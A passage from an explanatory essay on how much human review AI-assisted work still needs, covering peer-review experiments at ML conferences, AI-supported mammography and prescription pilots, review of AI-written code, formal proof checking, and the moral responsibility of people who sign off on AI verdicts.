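| Length of review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The second comparison randomised reviewers who were happy with either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed AI. The ban applied to 1,008 of them and the permissive policy to 912. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, the two groups' scores differed by an average of 0.002 points.

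The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers, rated them slightly higher in the first comparison but not in the second. Review length may explain part of that small gain, which halved when Kim and colleagues adjusted for it. In an earlier experiment at the NeurIPS conference, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

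### Why the lack of an effect is hard to interpret

After the review process ended, 1,486 reviewers and senior committee members answered an anonymous survey. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% reported using a language model. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that it disallowed, such as brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) or identifying the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). The true rates could be higher, because the survey excluded people whom ICML had already caught.

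The experiment therefore compared two instructions, rather than reviews written with and without AI. The more alike the two groups behaved, the smaller any difference between their scores would be. Kim and colleagues point out that the instructions did change behaviour. A detector classified 48% of the reviews from people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% from the other group. They conclude that non-compliance can't fully explain the null result.

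That is fair, but with a gap of 13 percentage points, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. The margin of error on the difference in scores was about 0.07 points either way. If AI matters only when it leaves a trace in the text, and the policy changed this for 13 reviews in every 100, the scores on those 13 could have moved by about 0.07/0.13, or half a point, without being detected, which is a lot when the average paper scores 3.3. If any use of AI matters, the gap between the groups was probably much wider (22.5% against 91.5% in the survey), and the undetected effect could be only about 0.1 points. Both calculations are approximate, because the detector makes mistakes and the survey covered more than the randomised reviewers.

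The first comparison is further diluted because papers under the permissive policy could also get reviewers who were under the ban. The published totals suggest that these reviewers wrote perhaps four in ten of the reviews. However, Kim and colleagues found similar results whatever the mix of reviewers.

The experiment provides decent evidence that officially allowing limited AI help doesn't noticeably inflate scores. That was a reasonable worry, since an earlier observational study by Russo Latona and colleagues had linked AI-assisted reviews to higher scores and more acceptances. Even with perfect compliance, though, the experiment would provide little evidence about letting AI judge papers, because neither policy allowed that. A stable acceptance rate also doesn't show that the same papers were accepted, or that the committee chose better ones.

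ICML found 398 reviewers who had used AI despite the ban and who also had papers at the conference, and it rejected 497 of those papers. But it flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, far fewer than the survey would suggest. argmin's blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* argues that the whole exercise is absurd because an onerous process naturally leads people to offload work to AI. Survey respondents who admitted questionable use often gave the same reason, along with confusion about what was allowed.

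Many respondents wanted conferences to stop policing reviewers' tools and hold reviewers accountable for what they sign. ICML's written policy already did this, but only 82.6% of reviewers who used AI said they stood behind all the substantive claims they had made. One respondent admitted that the AI may sometimes have influenced their final judgement, which suggests the anchoring that the permissive policy was supposed to prevent.

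### AI feedback on human reviews

ICLR had already tried a more cautious arrangement in 2025, in which the AI commented on the review rather than the paper. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 privately sent the reviewer suggestions about vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system wasn't given the reviewer's scores and didn't propose new criticisms, and the reviewer could ignore its suggestions. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

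Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because it excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they were already good. Across all selected reviews, the feedback raised the share revised by at least 13 percentage points. Reviewers adopted an estimated 12,222 suggestions, about one in six of those they received.

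Even small changes could be useful. One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The AI replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2 and asked what else the reviewer wanted to know. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. This saved the authors from answering a question they had already answered, but it also gave them a new request.

Thakkar and colleagues had two AI researchers compare original and revised reviews without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases, but these cases all came from reviewers who had followed more than 60% of the feedback they received. The result therefore shows that reviews improved when reviewers took most of the feedback, but it doesn't show that the average review improved this much. The researchers also judged the reviews on clarity, specificity and usefulness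 to the paper's authors, so they could prefer a revised review even if its criticisms were still mistaken.

Feedback also lengthened authors' replies by 6% and reviewers' responses to them by 5.5%. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. This design has an advantage over the ICML policies because reviewers formed and recorded their own judgement before receiving the AI's feedback. But like ICML's experiment, it affected the text of reviews more than committees' decisions.

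### An AI review for every paper

The AAAI conference went further in 2026, giving each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review one AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate steps, then criticised and revised its own draft. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It finished all the reviews in less than a day, for less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews were clearly labelled as such, gave no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewer.

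Biswas and colleagues then collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest differences for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that people hadn't considered (0.61). They rated AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions.

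Committee members thought AI and human reviews caught different problems. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked something a person would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

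These ratings come from volunteers who knew which reviews were AI-generated, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. Because every paper got an AI review, the pilot can't show how the reviews affected decisions. A small effect wouldn't be surprising if so few people changed their minds, although 13.8% of reviewers could still change the outcome for many borderline papers.

Tests with planted errors give firmer evidence about what the AI can find. Biswas and colleagues inserted 783 errors into published papers. Their system caught 64% of them, while a single prompt to the same kind of model caught 43%. The system caught 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, which is consistent with the complaints about novelty.

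Newer models seem to do much better, at least on medical papers. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that a team led by Ruslan Rust gave 15 models the papers from a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers caught 27% of the planted errors. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 96%, and even the weakest model caught more than half. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because a model keeps searching. Nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error, and a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw early has little reason to continue. That may explain part of the 69-point gap, but probably not all of it.

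### Should human reviews become optional?

A journal may not need human reviewers if AI finds more errors at a tiny fraction of the cost. King and Worthington (2026) argue in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that journals don't need them for many papers. They run rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to review drafts before submission to a journal. Times Higher Education reports that they took 134 of rapidPeer's human reviews, covering 124 papers, and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each. GPT-5.5, a different company's model, chose the AI review over the human one in every pair. Three former journal editors, who saw ten randomly chosen pairs, preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King said they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing.

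The AI judge's perfect score is weak evidence because Żatuchin found a preference for model-written text, which a judge from another company is likely to share. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) raises the related concern that AI judges may reward polished style when they are supposed to score depth or usefulness. The editors' verdict deserves more weight, but it rests on only ten pairs. If all three editors judged every pair, 87% corresponds to 26 of 30 judgements.

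The more serious problem is that neither the editors nor the AI judge saw the papers. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, argues that the evaluation therefore tested the form of the reviews and not their scholarship. An editor who hasn't read the paper can tell whether a criticism is clear and detailed, but often not whether it is true. The judges also scored the reviews against a fixed rubric, whereas a good human reviewer may skip most small faults and concentrate on the one that matters.

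Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite two. At the journal BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-generated rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Seungone Kim and 57 co-authors (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Kim and colleagues found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews that human reviewers didn't share, including limited knowledge of a subfield and harshness about minor issues, and concluded that AI should complement human reviewers.

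King and Worthington's most practical proposal is that journals stop using human reviews routinely. An author would submit a dossier containing the paper, an AI review generated with the journal's official prompt, and a response to that review. The editor would read the dossier, perhaps with a second AI review from a private prompt, and ask for a human review only when it seemed necessary. King imagines the process taking a week and a half. But King and Worthington warn that AI leans towards conventional ideas and could make science more uniform. King also asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science".

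A December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), suggests what journals could lose. Eight models reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Their combined reviews omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Nine AI systems then decided whether to accept or reject papers. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews.

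The test favours human reviewers, which makes it a weaker argument for keeping them than it sounds. The conferences had based their decisions on those same human reviews, so anyone who read the reviews would be more likely to reach the same decision, right or wrong. The count of missed weaknesses also leaves out problems that only AI noticed. Agreement with other people's ratings is a fairer measure, and on that measure the eight models together were equivalent to about 2.4 to 3 human reviewers, close to the number many papers get. The missed weaknesses still matter, because an editor who reads only AI reviews cannot tell which ones are missing.

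Akhil Bhardwaj, a management scholar at the University of Bath, raised a different objection in a Times Higher Education essay published before King and Worthington's paper. He argues that a peer does more than detect errors, because a peer belongs to the same community as the author, cares whether the finding is true, and can be questioned and persuaded. If an AI review in effect decides whether a paper is published, it is unclear whether the editor, the publisher or the AI company should answer for the decision, and each can deny responsibility.

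Error rates alone can't refute this argument, because it would hold even if the AI never made a mistake. But ordinary peer review often falls short of Bhardwaj's ideal too. Reviewers are usually anonymous, many never reply to the authors, and an editor can reject a paper without giving the authors a chance to respond. The dossier would guarantee a response and give the authors a named editor to persuade. That editor may not be able to judge a specialised paper without a specialist's help, which is probably the best practical reason to keep human reviewers for more than the occasional case.

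Two papers propose intermediate options. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends AI reviews that outsiders can audit and authors can respond to, with human reviewers keeping responsibility. It argues that even an AI less accurate than a person can help if it frees reviewers to spend more time where they are needed. *Ignore the Writing* (2026) proposes splitting each paper into a 1,500-word brief, which people would read to judge whether the research was worth pursuing, and an appendix of unlimited length, where AI would verify the methods and results. This split matches the strengths that the AAAI survey found, but nobody seems to have tried it at a real conference.

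### How consistent are the scores?

King and Worthington's dossier would give an AI review a lot of influence, so it matters whether the same paper would get the same review twice. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested this in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026). Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the team had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Most of the variation was small. Depending on the model, scores for 91.5% to 100% of papers stayed within one point across all ten runs.

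Voss considers even a one-point change between two readings of the same paper a basic failure. Human peer review falls far short of that standard. Thakkar and colleagues note that when NeurIPS sent some papers to two independent committees in 2014, the committees disagreed on about 25% of the decisions. If each committee accepted 25% of the papers, close to ICML's rate in 2026, that much disagreement would mean that each rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

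But these figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues ran the same model again, while NeurIPS replaced every person on the committee. A fairer comparison with Yang's test would have the same reviewer score a paper repeatedly with no memory of having read it, which is impossible. Switching to a new model is the closest AI equivalent to replacing the committee, and scores look much less stable across models.

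*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini on random samples of 183 and 60 submissions. The newer versions' acceptance rates were 52 and 53 percentage points lower. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. A journal that updated its official reviewer could therefore reject work in March that it would have accepted in February, even with the same prompt. It could adjust its threshold after each update, but it would need a set of papers whose decisions it already trusted.

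### What STOC asks authors to answer for

For its 2026 edition, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an optional AI review that checked mathematical rigour. STOC didn't pass these reviews to the programme committee, so authors could use them to find mistakes without the AI influencing the acceptance decision.

The STOC 2027 rules let authors and reviewers use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are also public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

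Under these rules, someone whose name is on the paper must understand the work well enough to explain it, but authors don't have to show that they found the proof or wrote the paper. This requirement is narrower than ICML's, which made reviewers responsible for every claim in a review, but it is easier to check. A conference can rarely tell who or what wrote a paragraph, but a committee member can watch a video and notice that the author has skipped the difficult step.

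An author can give a clear and sincere account of a proof that contains an error, so reviewers still have to check the proof unless a computer has already done so. The video also involves only one author, and the others might understand very little. That author could read out an explanation that an AI had written, and the committee would find out only by asking something the script didn't cover, which it can't do with a recording.

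## What has it done in medicine, software review and mathematics?

Conference organisers rarely find out whether they rejected the right papers. Doctors, programmers and mathematicians have a better chance of discovering a wrong verdict, because a missed tumour keeps growing, faulty code breaks, and a computer can check a proof line by line. But finding the error can take from seconds to years, which affects how much human review each field can safely give up.

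### One radiologist or two

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms in order to find cancers early. Many use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images independently. A consensus conference or an arbitrator may then have to settle the result (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). European guidelines recommend double reading, but several countries don't have enough radiologists to sustain it, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Double reading also misses many cancers, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% in Germany's programme between 2011 and 2016.

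The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. According to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, the AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to look at. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10.

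This resembles confidence-based routing, except that at least one radiologist still read every woman's images. The AI influenced how many radiologists read the images and where they looked, but the radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for further tests.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
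|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Assuming a baseline of two readings per woman, about one examination in eight still had a second reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

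Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the final results, which concern *interval cancers*, in the Lancet. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are a good test because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the original images. The interval-cancer rates in the table come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other.

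The trial found that AI-supported reading was *non-inferior*, meaning no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That claim is too strong, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The true rate with AI support could plausibly be anything from about a third lower to nearly a fifth higher than without it.

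The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here means the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found either at screening or in the interval afterwards. The clinical reference service epocrates gives a p-value of 0.031 for the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But radiologists with AI support found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Those extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Most, however, were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit.

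This procedure seems to be at least about as safe as double reading and to save a great deal of work. The trial can't show which part of the AI's help mattered, because the same women's images got both the risk scores and the marks. It also can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because there was no group whose images only the AI read. Radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often followed false suggestions, but any such mistakes in MASAI are already included in its results.

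MASAI used version 1.7 of a system called Transpara, and its results may not apply to later versions. When researchers ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would therefore send two readers more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but no more of the ones they miss. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the original images.

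Another arrangement keeps both radiologists and uses the AI as an independent third reader. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, the radiologists didn't see the AI's result, which protected their readings from anchoring. An examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement saves less work than MASAI's procedure, however, and most screening programmes are short of staff.

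### How far can a doctor step back?

MASAI kept at least one radiologist involved in every woman's screening, whereas a pilot in Utah is designed to remove doctors from most cases in stages. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions to adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the AI can choose among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

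ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the company's plan:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before it reaches the patient.
- Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app has escalated to a doctor.

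The sampling happens weekly according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), but monthly according to ABC News and HealthDay. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the AI can reach the next stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a "hard stop", a patient it should have sent to a doctor. The company adds that there must be no serious adverse events and that the state must approve each step in writing.

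If a share e of prescriptions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives about 3/n, the highest error rate that is still plausible when such a review finds nothing wrong.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Highest plausible error rate if all are fine | Chance of seeing an error if 1% are wrong | Chance of seeing an error if 0.1% are wrong |
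|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Even after 100 patients without an error, the true error rate could still be one in 33 prescriptions. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be about one in 167. These figures assume one prescription per patient and a physician who recognises every error.

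In the third stage, the sample's size depends on how popular the app becomes. If it issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a physician will see 100 of them. That is enough to notice quickly if a faulty update makes 5% of prescriptions wrong. But if one in 1,000 is wrong, the first error will take ten months on average to appear in the sample. Whatever the error rate, a random 10% sample includes on average only one error in ten, and if the physician recognises half of those, the review catches one in twenty. Sampling weekly instead of monthly would find errors sooner, but it wouldn't catch a larger share of them.

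The 10% sample is probably good enough for acne creams. The most likely harms are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says that patients have weekly check-ins and move to a clinician if they aren't improving. The sample therefore mainly has to catch mistakes that patients wouldn't notice. KSL also reports that Nolla is exploring birth control. The same sample would be a much weaker safeguard there, because a rare mistake could do much more damage before anyone noticed.

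The 95% agreement target is less demanding than it looks. An AI whose prescriptions physicians would reject 8% of the time has about an 18% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 cases. The two physicians also review the AI's prescription instead of choosing a treatment themselves, so anchoring could raise the agreement rate even if they judge independently of each other. The state could avoid this by having one of them choose from the same eight drugs before seeing the AI's choice.

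In Utah's earlier pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and the reported rate of physician agreement depends heavily on how agreement is counted. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, or 97% if agreement from either a first or a second physician is enough. The second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. Nobody seems to have checked in the same way for renewals that the first physician approved too easily.

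Physicians don't always agree with each other either, so 100% agreement would be an unreasonable target. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request at that point, so the result is weaker evidence that the AI is safe without supervision than that it is safe with it.

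### Who still reads the code?

Utah wrote down in advance when human review would shrink, but in software it has sometimes shrunk because reviewers couldn't keep up. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. AI now writes many of these changes, and the number of people who can read them hasn't grown as fast.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how much each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months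 among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

Output per developer roughly doubled, but He and colleagues attribute a gain of only about 1.5 times to AI. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21% of pull requests, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half.

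The percentages alone are slightly misleading because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number that people commented on rose from 39 to roughly 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99. The company mainly added a large amount of code that people never looked at, rather than taking people off review.

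The study measured defects indirectly, by how often developers reversed a change after merging it and how often they opened a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. Neither measure got worse. The share of reversals fell slightly, and in the 7 or 14 days after merging AI-written code, the developer was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase.

He and colleagues say that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds, which might be a warning. The data can't show whether the extra fixes were for old faults that developers finally had time to repair or new ones that the AI had introduced.

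The review figures also have a weaker basis than the productivity figures. They are trends at one company, with no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the decline in human review was due to AI. People may still have been careful when they did review code. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and they attracted slightly more human comments.

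*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular public code repositories and found that 61% had no recorded review. It found a recorded review involving a person for only about 16%, though maintainers may have read others without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that practice was becoming stricter. Among repositories with pull requests by agents, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

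Developers also seem to skip some reviews for sensible reasons. In the same study, among projects that merged pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests in AI research repositories less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that much of it came from a few very productive users of AI.

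*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey at a large multinational in which developers who used AI review more reported no less difficulty keeping up, although AI review was meant to relieve that pressure. Some also worried about over-reliance. An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

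In mathematics, too, AI can produce work faster than people can read it, but a computer can do one part of the review almost entirely. A *proof checker* is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how plausible the proof sounds. The program's core can be small enough for experts to examine closely, and other programs can repeat the check.

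Checking a formal proof is very different from asking an AI judge for a verdict, and it can prevent years of doubt. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of referees worked on it for years and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a large team finished a formal proof in 2014, which removed the remaining doubt about the steps.

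The checker can't confirm that the theorem means what its author intended. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they can't be negative, and dividing by zero gives zero. These conventions are harmless to people who know them, but a theorem that looks familiar may mean something slightly different in Lean.

Some mistakes in a formal statement are easier to notice than others. If someone formalises Fermat's Last Theorem and forgets to exclude zero, the statement is false (0³ + 1³ = 1³), so every attempt to prove it will fail, which will draw attention to the mistake. But if a statement is too weak, a proof may be easy to find, and the mistake is then harder to notice. In the extreme case, the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof checker will accept the proof even though the theorem applies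 to nothing.

This became a practical matter on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In its pure form, the theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had relied on it for decades without such a proof. The proof solves half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

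A formal proof of this result needs a formal definition of a quantum Yang–Mills theory, and most of the possible misunderstandings concern that definition. The official description of the prize problem requires a "non-trivial" theory. Mathematicians have long known how to construct theories in which particles never interact, so a definition that omitted this requirement might allow an easy proof of something nobody needed. The checker would accept every step of that proof, because the fault, like the chatbot's missing deadline, would be an omission.

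People therefore have to read the statement, every definition it depends on, and the list of axioms, even if they skip the proof. They can also test the definitions by checking that familiar examples satisfy them and that things which shouldn't satisfy them don't. It would help if an expert wrote their own statement of the theorem before reading the AI's, for the same reason that a reviewer should reach a first verdict alone.

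A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November, so this stage took about five weeks at most. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that the earlier human work the proof relies on had not received proper credit. A proof checker could not have raised this objection, because a formal proof lists the results it uses but needn't show who first thought of the strategy. An idea can also be essential to a proof without appearing in it as a lemma.

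People also have to judge which results are important. They had already done this for Yang–Mills, which had been on the prize list since 2000. But if an AI produced a thousand correct theorems on questions nobody had asked, mathematicians would have to decide which were worth reading on grounds other than correctness.

### How soon does an error come to light?

The three fields differ less in how good their AI is than in what happens after a wrong verdict.

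| Kind of error | What reveals it | How soon | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invalid step in a formal proof | The proof checker | Almost at once | Computing time, once a formal proof exists |
| A formal statement that doesn't say what its author meant | Experts who read the definitions | Weeks, or longer if nobody looks | Scarce experts' time |
| A fault in software | Tests, crashes, users or attackers | Seconds to years | From almost nothing to a serious outage |
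| An unsuitable acne prescription | The patient's skin, a check-in or a sampled review | Days to months | Usually mild discomfort and a physician's time |
| A cancer missed at screening | Symptoms or the next screening | Often months or years | A later diagnosis, and possibly a worse outcome |

The delay matters in screening because the procedure keeps running in the meantime, whereas a mathematician who breaks a formal proof finds out before anyone else has used it. Suppose a screening programme sees 50,000 women a year and a software update makes the AI worse at spotting one kind of tumour. Two years later, when the first group's interval cancers are nearly all known, another 100,000 women will have gone through the same procedure. The programme can shorten the wait by testing each update on old images whose outcomes it already knows, but that won't reveal a problem with new scanners or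 a change in how radiologists respond to the AI.

Software can resemble either case. If a change breaks a test, the developer can reverse it within minutes, so there is little reason for a person to read every line first. If a change opens a security hole, nothing may happen until an attacker finds it. The company in He and colleagues' study may have lost little by leaving the first kind of change to AI. But the study counted reversals and quick bug fixes, which mostly reveal errors of the first kind and would reveal almost none of the second.

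The agency's chatbot is closer to breast screening than to mathematics. A citizen who follows an answer that omits the deadline may not learn of the mistake until the claim fails months later, and may never connect it with the chatbot. The agency can make some errors easier to catch, for example by having ordinary code compare every date in an answer with the scheme's official rules. Its reviewers could then spend longer on answers whose faults only a careful reader would catch in time.

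## Is the person who signs off morally responsible?

If a citizen's claim fails because the chatbot left out a deadline, the agency can look up which reviewer approved the answer, but that doesn't settle whether the reviewer deserves blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes three meanings of "responsible". A scientist who drops a tube of poison because a fly gets in her eye is *causally* responsible for the deaths that follow. If she drops it on purpose, she is also *morally* responsible, so it is fair to blame her. In both cases she has *role* responsibility, the duties that come with her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

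Moral responsibility has two standard conditions. The *control condition* requires that a person had enough control over the action and its results, which usually means they could have acted differently and changed the outcome. The *knowledge condition* requires that they knew enough about what they were doing and what might follow.

Suppose two reviewers each work an eight-hour day. Ben approves 500 AI verdicts, with 58 seconds for each, while Carla examines ten, with 48 minutes for each. Both can reject a verdict, but Ben can't read an answer, look up the scheme's rules and compare the two in under a minute. If the AI judge is wrong 10% of the time, about 50 of the verdicts he approves each day are wrong, and he has no good way to tell which. He also has less control than his power to reject verdicts suggests, because spending ten minutes on each of 48 doubtful answers would fill his day.

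Ben therefore fails the knowledge condition for most individual verdicts. But he knows he isn't really checking them, so he may be responsible for letting the public think he is. If his manager set the quota, the manager probably met both conditions for that decision. If Ben could have taken longer but chose to rush, he caused his own ignorance.

Carla has time to meet both conditions, but that isn't enough if she sees only the AI's summary or if a manager routinely reverses her rejections. If she has the full answer and the rules in front of her and carelessly misses the deadline, it is fair to blame her.

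### The responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody meets both conditions, as Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument starts from ordinary products. A manual tells users what a machine will do, which gives them control over it and makes them responsible for how they use it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

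Machines that learn don't fit this pattern, because their behaviour depends on what they have encountered since leaving the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, so Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either responsible. Since society is unlikely to give up such machines, it faces a *responsibility gap*.

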